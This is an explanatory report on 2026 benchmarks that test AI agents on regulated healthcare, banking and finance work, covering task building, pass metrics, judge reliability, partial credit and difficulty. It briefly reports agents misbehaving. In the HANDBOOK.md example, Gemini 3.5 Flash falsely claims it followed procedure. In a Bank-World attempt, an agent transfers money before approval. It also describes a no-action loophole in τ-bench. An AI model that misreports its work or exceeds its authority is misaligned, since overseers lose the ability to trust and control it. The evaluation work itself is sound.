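# Benchmarks for AI agents in regulated professional work: task difficulty, case outcomes and small task counts

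## What these benchmarks test and why they have so few tasks

A benchmark for AI agents in regulated professional work is a fixed set of test cases, each modeled on a task that an employee does under written rules, such as asking an insurer to approve a scan or preparing a credit file. The agent handles each case in a simulated office, and the designers check whether the case reaches the correct outcome. Most of these benchmarks date from 2026, when companies were already using agents for such work. For example, OpenAI's *Advancing computer-use agents for healthcare teams* (2026) describes joint projects with Cigna Healthcare, CVS Health and others that apply agents to authorization requests, referrals, discharge planning and patient outreach.

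An agent is a language model that uses tools over many steps to finish a task. The model itself only produces text. The software around it, called the harness (or scaffold in some papers), gives the model a list of tools, runs the calls the model makes, returns the results and keeps the history. It repeats this loop until the work ends. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are harnesses. The same model can score differently in different harnesses, so each score on a leaderboard belongs to a configuration, meaning one model in one harness with fixed settings.

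A task is one benchmark case, with its instructions, starting state and grading rule. An attempt, which some papers call a trial, is one run of one configuration on one task. Language models can behave differently from run to run, so designers usually make several attempts at each task. An attempt passes when it meets the benchmark's full success rule. The terminal status of a case is the state in which it ends when handled correctly, such as approved, denied or returned for documents. A denial can therefore be a pass, as when an agent properly denies an insurance request that should be denied.

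### What makes the work regulated and long

In regulated work, written policy governs each decision, and the policy is usually not in the message that starts the task. In a typical case from HANDBOOK.md, a benchmark from the data company Surge AI, an agent at a specialty pharmacy prepares a request for an insurer's permission to treat a patient. The pharmacy's handbook requires staff to hold any request without laboratory results that are no more than six months old. The result in the patient's folder is one day too old. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash submitted the request without opening the file, then reported that it had followed the procedure strictly.

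*χ-Bench* (Chen, Metelski and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of healthcare administration, covers two further features of such work. Cases pass between roles with different duties and tools. At an insurer, a nurse may approve a request, ask for more information or escalate it to a physician, who may then have to discuss it with the requesting doctor. Some steps are therefore live conversations, in which the agent has to get information from another person a piece at a time.

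Handoffs in χ-Bench are also final, so the agent cannot edit or repeat a step after submitting or routing it. This makes long cases hard even for an agent that is good at each part. If an agent had an independent 95% chance of getting each of ten irreversible steps right, it would finish the whole case correctly only about 60% of the time. In software work, by contrast, an agent can often run a test, see the failure and try again.

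### How χ-Bench is set up

χ-Bench has 75 tasks, 25 in each of three domains. In prior authorization (PA), the agent works for a clinic that needs an insurer's permission before giving a treatment. It checks the patient's coverage, gathers evidence, submits a packet of documents and deals with the insurer's response. In utilization management (UM), the agent sits on the insurer's side and reviews such a request, which it may approve, deny or pend, meaning put on hold for more information. In care management (CM), the agent plays a nurse who contacts a high-risk patient, obtains consent, carries out an assessment and writes a care plan.

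One PA task concerns a 67-year-old man with newly diagnosed lung cancer whose doctor has requested a whole-body scan. The insurer requires four kinds of document for this scan. The pathology report is in the clinic's files but missing from the packet, and the consultation note lacks a required statement of how the scan would affect treatment. The agent has to notice both gaps, attach the report, ask the doctor for an addendum and resubmit the request. The task is difficult because the agent must compare the file with the policy and then complete the correction, not because it requires rare medical knowledge.

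The cases run in a simulator of 20 healthcare applications, which Chen and colleagues filled with 50 invented patients, about 90 invented healthcare workers and about 5,000 chart entries. Agents operate the applications through 87 tools (30 for PA, 41 for UM and 16 for CM) designed to mirror what a human user could do on screen. A case can have any of 29 statuses, with explicit rules about which may follow which. As in a real office, actions have effects elsewhere. For example, a clinic's submission opens an intake record at the insurer.

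The agent has a handbook of 1,290 documents, which Chen and colleagues developed with clinicians and operations leaders at Johns Hopkins Medicine. Its table of contents points to separate manuals for the PA specialist, the UM reviewer and the care manager. The handbook also includes software tutorials and a medical library with insurers' policies and drug criteria. The task instructions give only the role, the case, the workspace and the basic rules, so the agent has to find the procedure in the handbook. To pass, an attempt must satisfy both automatic checks of the simulator's records and a language model's judgment.

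### From 523 candidates to 75 tasks

Generating cases was the easy part of building the benchmark. For each candidate, Chen and colleagues' pipeline first picked the case's end state. Claude Opus 4.7 then wrote the material that would lead to it: the patient's chart, the submission packet or the patient's personality, and the grading criteria. Each required fact and grading criterion had to cite a section of policy or, for care plans, an entry in a standard nursing classification. The pipeline produced 523 candidates.

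Every candidate then had to clear three automatic gates:

1. Each expected action and each grading criterion leads to a real cited passage.
2. The chart and the grading criteria support each other, and the chart does not spell out the correct path. Otherwise an agent could pass by paraphrasing the chart.
3. A scripted reference solution runs through the simulator and reaches a single valid end state. Its length, the depth of its decision tree and the number of irreversible steps must also fit one of three difficulty bands, the labels Easy, Moderate and Hard.

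Candidates that failed at gate 1 or gate 2 went back to the model with a note describing the fault, for up to three retries. Those that failed the reference run were discarded immediately. After the gates, 172 candidates remained, a third of the original number.

An annotator then worked through each case by hand in the simulator, and the recorded path became the reference answer. Each task's review panel included at least one practicing healthcare worker with the right credential, such as a physician for physician reviews, and a separate clinician who checked that the role's tools were sufficient to do the job. Five of the paper's authors examined the policy text, the simulator state and the grading. The people who wrote the charts did not see the reference answers, so their wording could not give away the grading criteria. The panel settled disagreements by vote and sent clinical disputes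 that remained after a vote to a board-certified arbiter.

The final set has 75 tasks, one in seven of the candidates. A person needs 21 steps on average to finish a task, and at most 40. Chen and colleagues made this last cut partly for quality and partly to balance difficulty, diagnosis, and starting and final states, so some of the 97 cases they cut after the automatic gates may have been sound.

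### Three scores from the same attempts

With several attempts at each task, designers can compute three different scores. Let n be the number of attempts at a task and c the number that pass. Write C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b items from a, which is zero when b is larger than a. The formulas for a single task are:

- pass@1 = c / n
- pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)
- pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

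The benchmark's score is the average over tasks, all weighted equally, so pass@1 is the average share of attempts that pass. The other two measures are based on drawing k of the n attempts at random. The chance that the draw contains only failures is C(n − c, k) / C(n, k). One minus this is pass@k, the estimated chance that at least one of k attempts passes. The chance that the draw contains only passes is C(c, k) / C(n, k), which is pass^k, the estimated chance that all k attempts pass.

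Take a toy benchmark of four tasks with three attempts each:

| Task | Passes out of 3 | pass@1 | pass@2 | pass^2 | pass@3 | pass^3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 2/3 | 1 | 1/3 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 50% | 67% | 33% | 75% | 25% |

The same twelve attempts score 75% under pass@3, which requires at least one success in three attempts at a task, and 25% under pass^3, which requires all three to succeed. Pass@k suits work where a user can inspect several drafts and keep the best. Chen and colleagues regard pass^3 as the operationally meaningful measure for healthcare administration, where each case must be handled correctly and nobody can choose among three submissions.

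Rupawalla (2026) points out in *Bank-World*, a benchmark of banking tasks, that pass^k is the probability of k fresh successes only if attempts at a given task are independent and follow the same distribution. Scores also depend on how a benchmark treats attempts that fail to finish. χ-Bench counts an attempt as a failure if it reaches the 30-minute limit without finishing the case, whereas *DAYJOB* (Finley, Panavas and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of healthcare and finance work, leaves attempts that end in an error, including a time-out, out of the task's average. An agent that often ran out of time would look better under *DAYJOB*'s rule.

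### The results of May 2026 and what they cost

Chen and colleagues tested 30 configurations with three attempts per task, for a total of 6,750 attempts. The company actAVA published the launch release, *Claude, GPT, Gemini Agents Fail 72% of U.S. Healthcare Workflows*, on May 20, 2026. The table lists some of the configurations and the cost of running each one on the whole benchmark.

| Harness | Model | pass@1 | pass^3 | Mean cost per attempt | Cost of 225 attempts |
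|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.6 | 28.0% | 18.7% | $6.47 | $1,456 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26.2% | 12.0% | $1.30 | $293 |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.7 | 24.4% | 10.7% | $9.91 | $2,230 |
| Codex | GPT-5.5 | 20.9% | 9.3% | $1.29 | $290 |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | GLM-5.1 | 18.7% | 12.0% | $0.27 | $61 |
| OpenClaw | Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.3% | 4.0% | $11.48 | $2,583 |
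| OpenClaw | Grok 4.3 | 0.4% | 0.0% | $2.66 | $599 |

The best configuration, Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, passed 63 of its 225 attempts. Over three attempts at each of the 75 tasks, it solved 29 tasks at least once and 14 every time. No configuration reached 20% on pass^3, the share of tasks solved in all three attempts. Opus 4.6 led in UM with 41.3%, Opus 4.7 in CM with 32.0%, and GPT-5.5 in PA with 29.3%. GPT-5.5 passed 1.3% of its attempts in CM, so its overall score of 20.9% is a poor guide to its performance in any one domain.

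More expensive configurations did not reliably score higher. Opus 4.7 in OpenClaw was the most expensive, but GLM-5.1 scored slightly higher at about one fortieth of the cost.

Two variants of the benchmark were harder still. In one, the agent received all 25 cases of a domain in a single session, as an employee with a full queue would. Opus 4.7 in Claude Code and GPT-5.5 in Codex averaged 3.8% between them, opening many cases at once and leaving most unfinished. In the other, which used 23 of the PA tasks, one agent played the clinic and a second played the insurer. An attempt passed only if both sides met every check. The score was zero, down from 30.4% for the clinic's agent alone.

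The cases are within a competent employee's ability. A healthcare worker who had no part in building the benchmark completed 13 of 15 sampled tasks. But this was one person attempting a fifth of the set, and Chen and colleagues list a strong human baseline on all the tasks as future work.

The 28.0% figure dates from May 2026 and is no longer the record. Backlist's *Claude Code sets a CHI-Bench healthcare-agent record* reports a new high by Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code but doesn't give the score. Newer models have improved quickly on similar work. When Surge AI launched HANDBOOK.md, the best models passed about 20 to 22% of attempts. A later leaderboard on Surge AI's *DAYJOB* page for tax work lists Claude Opus 5.5 at 52.3%.

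### Why the task counts stay small

Multiple-choice tests of medical knowledge have thousands of questions; MedXpertQA, one of the harder ones, has 4,460. A long regulated case costs far more to produce than a multiple-choice question, and most of the cost is expert time. Chen and colleagues estimate that the whole χ-Bench project cost about $30,000, half for calls to language models and half for human labor. At the $55 an hour they paid outside clinicians, the entire labor budget would have bought about 270 hours, or less than four hours per finished task. The budget also leaves out much of the work, because the authors who reviewed every task received only their ordinary salaries.

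Larger cases take more expert time. The professionals who wrote DAYJOB's 50 healthcare tasks estimated that a colleague would need an average of 13.6 hours per task. Doing each task once would take about 680 hours, or cost some $37,000 at χ-Bench's hourly rate. Every task also had to go through three layers of review.

The setting also takes a lot of work to build. For HANDBOOK.md, Surge AI's experts wrote ten base handbooks. The builders then changed the decisive rules for every task, so that no two tasks share a policy, and gave each task its own inbox, message history, calendar and files. χ-Bench avoids some of this work because all 25 tasks in a domain share one simulated population.

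Running the tasks also costs money, and the cost grows with the number of tasks multiplied by the number of configurations and the number of attempts per task. At the average prices that Chen and colleagues report, the 6,750 attempts cost about $13,000. If they had kept all 172 candidates that passed the automatic gates, the same experiment would have needed 15,480 attempts and cost about $30,000, as much as the entire project. DAYJOB's 130 tasks, with 30 configurations and five attempts per task, require 19,500 attempts, each with a six-hour limit. Grading adds to the cost, since the language model that judges each attempt gets at least 40 minutes to inspect the files.

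Designers can spend the same budget on more tasks or on more attempts at each one. Rupawalla ran each of four models eight times per task on only 50 tasks, for a total of 1,600 attempts. Surge AI ran four attempts per task on HANDBOOK.md.

None of this sets a firm limit on the number of tasks. A few thousand dollars more would have paid for a larger χ-Bench run, and the designers had more candidate tasks. Larger collections of professional tasks exist, but their tasks may be less substantial. GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of work from 44 occupations, has 1,320 tasks. Finley and colleagues found that the 220 tasks in its public subset averaged 1.2 input files and an estimated 6.7 hours of work, compared with 19.8 files and 13.6 hours for their own healthcare tasks. GDPval also gives the model a detailed brief, whereas much of the work in a DAYJOB task is finding out what the job requires.

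The table below compares χ-Bench with other benchmarks that test agents on workplace tasks. HealthAdminBench, which the leaderboard site Steel.dev tracks, is the most similar to χ-Bench. Its agents handle authorizations, appeals and equipment orders by clicking through simulated web portals. In the airline part of τ-bench, a 2024 benchmark, an agent serves a simulated customer while following a policy a few pages long. APEX-Agents and EnterpriseOps-Gym are larger collections of professional and enterprise tasks.

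| Benchmark | Kind of work | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Bank-World | Banking | 50 |
| DAYJOB, healthcare | Clinical, pharmacy, billing and compliance work | 50 |
| τ-bench, airline | Customer service | 50 |
| HANDBOOK.md | Finance, medical billing, insurance, logistics, HR | 65 |
| χ-Bench | Healthcare administration | 75 |
| DAYJOB, finance | Valuation, credit, fund operations, audit | 80 |
| HealthAdminBench | Healthcare administration | 135 |
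| APEX-Agents | Professional services | 480 |
| EnterpriseOps-Gym | Enterprise operations | 1,150 |

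## What counts as passing a task

After an attempt, the grader has the records the agent left in the simulated office and the reasoning it wrote down while working. A program can check the records. Because the reasoning has to be read and judged, most of these benchmarks use a second language model (the judge) to assess it against a written list of criteria (the rubric). In χ-Bench, an attempt passes only if both the program and the judge pass it.

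### Checking the final records

A final-state check compares the records after an attempt with those that a correct attempt would leave. For χ-Bench's authorization and insurance-review tasks, Chen and colleagues' program checks that the case has the right final status and went to the right reviewers, that each stage's forms have the right entries, and that the required letters exist. An attempt also fails if the agent changed the records of a patient or case outside the task. In care management, the program checks that the agent recorded the patient's consent before starting an assessment. The care plan must also contain at least two nursing diagnoses, each with a target and an intervention.

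Such checks give the same answer every time. Rupawalla reran 25,952 of them on Bank-World's 1,600 saved attempts, and every verdict matched the original. The hard part is deciding what to check. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) sets three conditions: the answer key should include every end state that a correct attempt could reach, the check should also cover records that ought to stay unchanged, and the end state should be complex enough that a trivial change cannot produce it.

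Two Bank-World tasks show how a check can be too narrow or too loose. In one, the agent credits a merchant for returned goods, less processing fees. It may credit the net amounts, or credit the full amounts and charge the fees separately. Both leave the same balance, so Rupawalla's check accepts either. In the other, the agent divides $40,000 in cash among three partners. Fifteen attempts paid out exactly $40,000 but gave one partner $165 too much, because the agent ignored an unpaid $275 debt that counted toward her share. A check of the total would have passed all fifteen, so the program checks each partner's payment.

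An agent can also create correct records without having permission to create them. In a Bank-World task about the sale of a truck, the customer wants to keep some of the proceeds for payroll but does not say how much. The agent learns the amount, $6,000, only if it asks. Rupawalla constructed an attempt in which the agent guessed $6,000 without asking. The attempt passed every programmed check and failed only the judged criterion that required the customer's instruction before the payment.

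### Judging the work against a rubric

χ-Bench's judge is Claude Opus 4.7. For each stage of an authorization or insurance review, it grades whether the agent's reasoning rests on the correct policy section, whether the findings match the patient's chart and whether the decision follows from the stated reasons. The rubric names the required policy sections, so clinically plausible reasoning without the right citation fails. In care management, the judge also grades whether the agent's way of speaking suited the patient. It votes three times on each item, and the majority decides.

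Judges differ in how much they can inspect. DAYJOB's judge, Claude Opus 4.8, can open every file, run code and recalculate figures. It is instructed not to accept the agent's closing message as evidence of what a file contains. Bank-World's judges have no tools and read a packet of evidence that a program assembles. In 780 of the 800 multi-turn attempts, the program shortened the packet to fit, and Rupawalla could not establish whether the missing material would have changed any verdict.

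The judge strongly affects χ-Bench scores. Chen and colleagues report that the program and the judge agreed on 65.6% of the 5,012 attempts that both graded. When the program failed an attempt, the judge also failed it 90.3% of the time. Both passed 864 attempts. These figures imply that in nearly 30% of the attempts the program passed the records but the judge failed the work, while the reverse happened in about 5%. If the program alone had graded the attempts, more than twice as many would have passed.

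### How reliable χ-Bench's judge is

A healthcare worker who had not helped to build the benchmark graded nine attempts by the leading configuration, Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code. The worker and the judge agreed on 66 of 69 rubric decisions (96%). Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.706. It is lower than the raw agreement because most decisions were passes, so two graders would have agreed on about 85% of them by chance. The worker and the judge agreed on the overall result for eight of the nine attempts. The judge passed seven attempts, and the worker passed six of those seven. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because it covers one human grader, one configuration and only three attempts that the worker failed.

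Chen and colleagues also had a second model, GLM-5.2, regrade every attempt by three configurations.

| Configuration | pass@1, Claude judge | pass@1, GLM judge | pass^3, Claude judge | pass^3, GLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code | 28.0% | 21.8% | 18.7% | 14.7% |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 20.9% | 20.9% | 9.3% | 8.0% |
| GLM-5.1 in OpenAI Agents SDK | 18.7% | 16.4% | 12.0% | 10.7% |

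The two judges agreed on 88.1% of attempts, but switching to the GLM judge nearly erased Opus 4.6's lead. Its passes fell from 63 to 49, while GPT-5.5 stayed at 47. The original judge belongs to the same model family as Opus 4.6, so favoritism is one possible explanation. But the GLM judge was also harder on GLM-5.1, a model from its own family, so it may apply a stricter standard. People would need to grade the disputed attempts to determine which judge was right.

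The judge's three votes were not unanimous only 6.6% of the time, which shows that the judge is consistent, but it could still be biased.

Newer judges can agree more closely with each other, but the choice of judge can still change a ranking. In Bank-World, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 agreed on about 97% of judged criteria. On the multi-turn tasks, Opus 5.5 had the highest average score when Sol graded and Gemini 4 Argon had the highest when Opus graded, by a margin of 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1.

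### Meeting every criterion

A benchmark that grades with a rubric needs a rule for combining the verdicts on individual criteria into one result. DAYJOB uses the strictest possible rule, under which an attempt passes only if it meets every criterion. Each task starts with a short request like one a colleague might send, averaging 49 words in healthcare and 81 in finance. After the agent finishes, the judge applies yes-or-no criteria, with a median of 47.5 per task in healthcare and 57.5 in finance. Most concern the substance of the work, such as whether a figure is within a stated tolerance. Others prohibit specific errors, such as inventing test results.

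Finley and colleagues also calculated scores under looser rules. The table gives the results for the leading configuration, Claude Opus 5.5.

| Rule | Healthcare | Finance |
|---|---|---|
| Every criterion met | 24.7% | 23.9% |
| At most one criterion missed | 37.8% | 32.9% |
| At least 90% of criteria met | 62.4% | 58.3% |

Half of the leader's failed healthcare attempts met at least 90% of the criteria. The median configuration's healthcare score rises from 0.6% under the strict rule to 6.4% at the 90% threshold.

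The strict rule is very demanding when a task has many criteria. Suppose a task has 50 criteria and an agent meets each one with probability 0.98, independently of the others. The agent's chance of meeting them all is 0.98^50, or about 36%. If the rule allowed one miss, the agent's chance of passing would be about 74%.

Many real criteria rest on the same fact, so they are not independent. In one DAYJOB finance task, the agent compares the cost of processing checks in-house with the cost of outsourcing. Qwen 3.8 Max counted electronic payments as printed checks and used a volume of 2,838 for 2025 instead of 138, which distorted the cost comparison and led to the wrong recommendation. An agent that gets the count right has a good chance of getting the dependent figures right too. Misses therefore tend to occur together, which makes a perfect attempt more likely than it would be if the criteria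 were independent. In the extreme case, where an agent either meets all 50 criteria or misses them all, the pass rate would be 98%.

In DAYJOB's results, missed criteria were concentrated in some attempts. Opus 5.5 passed 24.7% of attempts when it had to meet every criterion, 37.8% with one miss allowed, and 62.4% at the 90% threshold. If criteria were independent, an agent with the same 24.7% pass rate on 50-criterion tasks would pass about 60% with one miss allowed and more than 99% at the 90% threshold. More than a third of Opus 5.5's attempts missed over a tenth of the criteria, partly because some tasks are much harder than others.

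A looser threshold can pass an attempt that gives bad advice on the main question, because DAYJOB's criteria all count equally. In one task, a fund administrator asks whether anything should stop the first reports from going to a new client. Someone has entered a share price quoted in South African cents as if it were in rand, so a holding worth about $260,000 appears as $26 million. One of the 20 criteria requires the agent to recommend holding the reports until the price is corrected. An agent could find the error and state its size, but advise releasing the reports once someone confirms the unit of the quoted price. The client could then receive reports that still contain a $25.7 million error, even though the attempt would miss only one criterion and pass at a 95% threshold.

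### Agents that do nothing

In some tasks, the agent should refuse the request and leave the database unchanged, such as when a customer asks an airline for a ticket change that the rules forbid. An agent that never started work would also leave the database unchanged, so it would pass a final-state check too. A no-action control tests for this problem by grading an attempt in which the agent does nothing.

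Zhu and colleagues ran such a control on τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark. An agent that returned empty responses scored 38% on the airline tasks, while an agent based on GPT-4o scored 35%. Every task the empty-response agent passed involved a request that was impossible by design, and success meant leaving the database unchanged. Such tasks made up 6% of the retail tasks. Requiring success on repeated attempts does not lower the score, because an idle agent behaves the same way each time. UIUC Kang Lab's *Agentic Benchmark Checklist*, the study's code repository, lists the agent's score as 38% on pass^k for any k.

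The 38% figure applies to the original τ-bench, and the lab has since released a patch that removes the loophole. Princeton University's leaderboard page *τ-bench (airline, original)* lists known problems in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, including answer keys that break the airline's own policy. *τ-bench (airline, clean)* keeps the other 26. Sierra, the company behind τ-bench, has adopted fixes from outside users, and its *tau2 bench* repository reports more than 75 fixes across the airline, retail and banking tasks. Barres, an author of the benchmark's second version, dates the release with community fixes to March 2026. Airline scores from before and after these corrections are not directly comparable.

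Rupawalla ran no-action controls on all 50 Bank-World tasks. On 45 of them, an idle agent fails a mandatory requirement and scores zero. For the other five, Rupawalla calculated only the highest possible score, assuming that the judge would accept every criterion left to it. Those limits range from 0.67 to 0.90, so an idle agent cannot fully pass any task, but the controls do not rule out a high score on those five.

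χ-Bench's denials are less exposed to this problem than τ-bench's refusals. To deny a request, the agent must record a decision and send a letter, so an agent that did nothing would leave the case open and fail.

A good grader also has to accept correct work and catch small errors. Rupawalla confirmed that every Bank-World task has a reference solution that earns full marks, then made 141 changes to multi-turn solutions, such as omitting a payment or altering its amount by one cent. The programmed checks caught 120 of these changes, and the simulator blocked another eight that duplicated actions. Of the remaining 13, six omitted actions that only the judge assesses, and seven left other valid evidence in place.

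### The argument over partial credit

The argument for strict scoring is that one wrong item can make a regulated filing fail. In χ-Bench's lung-cancer case, the insurer requires four kinds of document to approve the scan, so a packet with only three is 75% complete but does not get approval.

An attempt can fail because the agent lacked permission, just as it can fail because a document is missing. In one Bank-World attempt, Gemini 4 Argon had approval to transfer $43,650, then found evidence that the correct amount was $51,800. It asked for a new approval but made the larger transfer while the request was still pending. The manager approved the request about three minutes later. The attempt scored zero because the agent had moved the money without authority, even though the amount was correct.

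The main objection to all-or-nothing scores is that they discard information. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 46 long computing tasks, each divided into separately graded parts. Ten models completed no task perfectly, so a strict score would rank them as equals. Yet 62.8% of all runs earned between 5% and 95% of the available credit. Ninety runs earned at least 75% but missed the 95% pass mark, compared with 50 that passed. With partial scores, a developer can see that a model is improving before it completes any task. DAYJOB has a similar tie at the bottom, where ten of its 30 configurations never passed a healthcare attempt.

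Partial credit also changes what a benchmark measures. Li and colleagues found only a moderate correlation (0.74) between models' pass rates and their average partial scores. Their tasks are mostly technical and scientific, where a half-finished program may still be useful to whoever continues the work. An incomplete insurance request may also be useful to a colleague who finishes it, but not if the agent has already submitted it.

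Strict scoring also magnifies grading mistakes, so long rubrics need especially accurate judges. If a judge had an independent 2% chance of wrongly rejecting each correct item, flawless work on a 50-criterion task would pass only 36% of the time.

Bank-World's scoring is a compromise. Each criterion has a weight, and some requirements are mandatory. For single-turn tasks, the score is:

score = G × (total weight of criteria met) / (total weight of all criteria)

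The gate G is 1 if the attempt meets every mandatory requirement and 0 otherwise. Multi-turn tasks have the same gate, but half of the score comes from the programmed checks and half from the rubric. A full pass still requires everything to be correct.

On an equipment-financing task, Gemini did the main work correctly in seven of eight attempts but overwrote a note without keeping a fact about the earlier review. Each of those seven attempts scored 0.93. Claude Opus 5.5 overpaid two suppliers by a total of $21,320 in five of its eight attempts, and seven of the eight scored zero. A strict rule would count Gemini's seven attempts the same as an attempt with a serious payment error.

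With the gates, few attempts earn partial credit. Of the 1,600 attempts, 658 passed fully, 812 scored zero and 130 scored in between. The method also depends on which requirements the designers make mandatory. For example, if DAYJOB had a gate on the recommendation to hold the fund's reports, the attempt with the $25.7 million error would fail at any threshold.

The strict pass rate is the relevant figure for a claim that an agent can finish cases without review, provided that the rubric contains only genuine requirements. Partial scores are more useful for finding where an agent fails and whether a new version is improving. Both kinds of score are hard to interpret without knowing the scoring rule. In the original DAYJOB results from Finley and colleagues, an agent passes a task only if it meets every criterion, but Surge AI's tax edition of October 2026 uses a 95% threshold, so the same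 pass rate on the tax tasks represents a lower standard of work.

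## Sorting tasks by difficulty

Chen and colleagues label χ-Bench's lung-cancer scan request Hard because the insurer requires four kinds of document for it. The same case might have received a different label if difficulty were measured instead by how long it takes a clerk or how often agents fail it.

Difficulty can mean three things in these benchmarks. Structural difficulty is a property of the case, such as the number of documents it involves. Human difficulty is the time a skilled person takes, or how often skilled people succeed. Agent-based difficulty is how poorly a chosen panel of agents scores. A task can be hard in one sense and easy in another, so a claim that an agent "handles hard cases" means little unless the reader knows how the designer chose those cases.

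### Counting features of the case

χ-Bench uses structural difficulty, with a separate rule for each domain:

| Domain | Feature | Easy | Moderate | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PA | Kinds of document the packet must contain | 0 | 1–3 | 4 or more |
| UM | Policy criteria on the path to the decision | 5 or fewer | 6–9 | 10 or more |
| CM | Patient's attitude to enrolling | Engaged | Hesitant | Refusing |

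The PA rule counts the distinct kinds of document on the insurer's published list for the procedure. The UM rule treats the insurer's policy as a decision tree and counts the clinical criteria on the path to the correct decision. One Moderate task concerns a 52-year-old man who may need an overnight sleep study. Nine criteria apply, including symptoms that have lasted at least 30 days and a score of at least 10 on a sleepiness scale. For each criterion, the agent must cite the policy, find the evidence in the chart and record whether the patient qualifies. The count ranges from 0 to 50 across the 25 UM tasks, with a mean of 9.2.

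The CM rule depends on how readily the simulated patient agrees to join the program. An Engaged patient consents after the agent does one or two specific things. A Refusing patient consents only if the agent meets every listed requirement and makes none of the listed mistakes. For example, with a 76-year-old retired teacher who has post-traumatic stress disorder, the agent must meet five requirements, including checking that she can talk privately before raising a sensitive subject and telling her that she can enroll without describing her trauma. She will not consent during that call if the agent makes any of seven mistakes, such as pressing her to involve her daughter.

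The paper's main text describes the bands differently, by the number of tool calls and the depth of the decision tree, but the published results by band follow the rules in the table above. These results pool all 30 configurations, so each task contributes 90 attempts.

| Domain | Band | Tasks | pass@1 | pass^3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PA | Easy | 7 | 15.6% | 7.1% |
| PA | Moderate | 13 | 12.5% | 7.2% |
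| PA | Hard | 5 | 12.2% | 5.3% |
| UM | Easy | 9 | 28.1% | 13.7% |
| UM | Moderate | 9 | 19.1% | 11.1% |
| UM | Hard | 7 | 5.9% | 1.4% |
| CM | Easy | 3 | 11.5% | 0.0% |
| CM | Moderate | 7 | 8.9% | 1.0% |
| CM | Hard | 15 | 4.4% | 0.2% |

The UM bands separate the tasks most clearly, with pass@1 falling from 28.1% to 5.9%. In CM, pass@1 falls by more than half. The PA bands differ by only 3.4 percentage points, mainly because agents' success there depends much more on how the case should end than on the number of documents.

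In the paper's table, pass^3 falls from 7.1% for PA Easy to 5.3% for PA Hard, a drop of about a quarter, but Chen and colleagues describe it as roughly an order of magnitude. That description would fit UM, where pass^3 falls from 13.7% to 1.4%. They also correctly note that pass^3 is near zero for Refusing patients in CM, but it is exactly zero for Engaged patients. In all of CM, only three of the 750 pairings of a configuration with a task produced three passes, too few to test whether the bands sort tasks by difficulty.

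The difficulty labels also aren't comparable across domains. Agents passed Hard PA tasks slightly more often than Easy CM tasks (12.2% vs. 11.5%). Of the 27 Hard tasks, 15 are in CM, so a single score for all Hard tasks would mostly reflect performance on CM tasks.

Even in UM, the number of criteria may not determine how hard a task is. Agents passed 21.6% of attempts at surgical requests, which have the longest decision chains, compared with the UM average of 18.7%. They passed only 1.7% of attempts at the two specialty drug tasks.

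Difficulty also depends on the stage at which the agent takes over. In four UM tasks, the agent starts at the peer-to-peer stage, where it must defend or revise a preliminary denial in a live discussion with the patient's doctor. Chen and colleagues call this the hardest starting point because the conversation is adversarial, but agents passed 55% of attempts at these tasks. The four tasks account for nearly half of all UM passes. If most of them are in the Easy band, they could explain much of the decline from Easy to Hard. The results by band do not separate the effect of the starting stage from that of the number of criteria.

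Getting consent is likewise only part of a CM task. Agents failed 88% of their attempts with Engaged patients, because they still had to complete an assessment and a care plan after getting consent.

Structural rules still have practical advantages. A designer can apply them before running any agent, and the labels stay fixed as agents improve. An insurer could count the criteria in its own cases and compare the counts with the benchmark's. The risk is that designers will count features that are easy to count but don't reflect difficulty. *EVOCOWORK* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 240 office tasks, points out that a large table may need only a simple change, while a single workbook may need repairs to many linked formulas.

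Splitting tasks by structure works best when the groups are very different. The automation company UiPath built UI-CUBE, which has 136 simple tasks, such as choosing a date in a calendar, and 90 complex ones, such as preparing an expense report with receipts. Five agents from 2025 scored 67% to 85% on the simple tasks and 9% to 17% on the complex ones.

### Measuring difficulty by human performance

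UiPath also asked people who had never used the applications to attempt its tasks. They succeeded on 97.9% of the simple tasks and 61.2% of the complex ones. Agents also did worse on the complex tasks, but partly for different reasons. UiPath attributes some of the human failures to inexperience with software such as Salesforce and SAP, and some to writing JSON, a strict data format, by hand. Language models, though, write JSON fluently. The success rate of first-time users does not limit what trained employees or agents can do, although UiPath calls the 61.2% a realistic ceiling for current AI systems.

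χ-Bench's human baseline is much smaller. The healthcare worker who completed 13 of 15 tasks attempted five in each domain, completing all five in PA and four each in UM and CM. Both failures involved interpreting policy. The CM sample included three Refusing patients, so the worker succeeded with at least two of them. Agents passed 4.4% of attempts in that band.

With only 15 tasks, the worker's true success rate is uncertain. A 95% confidence interval is a range computed by a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated samples. If a worker completes 13 of the 15 tasks, the exact interval is about 60% to 98%. A worker with a true rate of 60% would complete 13 or more tasks about 2.5% of the time, and one with a true rate of 98% would complete 13 or fewer about equally rarely.

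Even the interval's lower limit is more than twice the best configuration's 28.0%, which is good evidence that this nurse can do the work. But the interval does not cover differences between workers, and another nurse might do much better or worse. The baseline also cannot be used to sort tasks by difficulty, because the nurse tried no task more than once and left 60 untried. Distinguishing a task that 90% of workers complete from one that 60% complete would take about 30 workers per task.

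The time a person needs for a task measures its difficulty more finely than a single pass or failure does, and designers can estimate it without hiring people to do every task. In DAYJOB, the creator of each healthcare task chose one of eight ranges for the time a professional would need, from 1–2 hours to more than 40 hours. Finley and colleagues calculated a mean of 13.6 hours, using the middle of each range and counting "more than 40" as 40. The median is lower, in the 5–10 hour range, but 32% of the tasks have estimates of 20 hours or more. The finance tasks average 16.6 hours.

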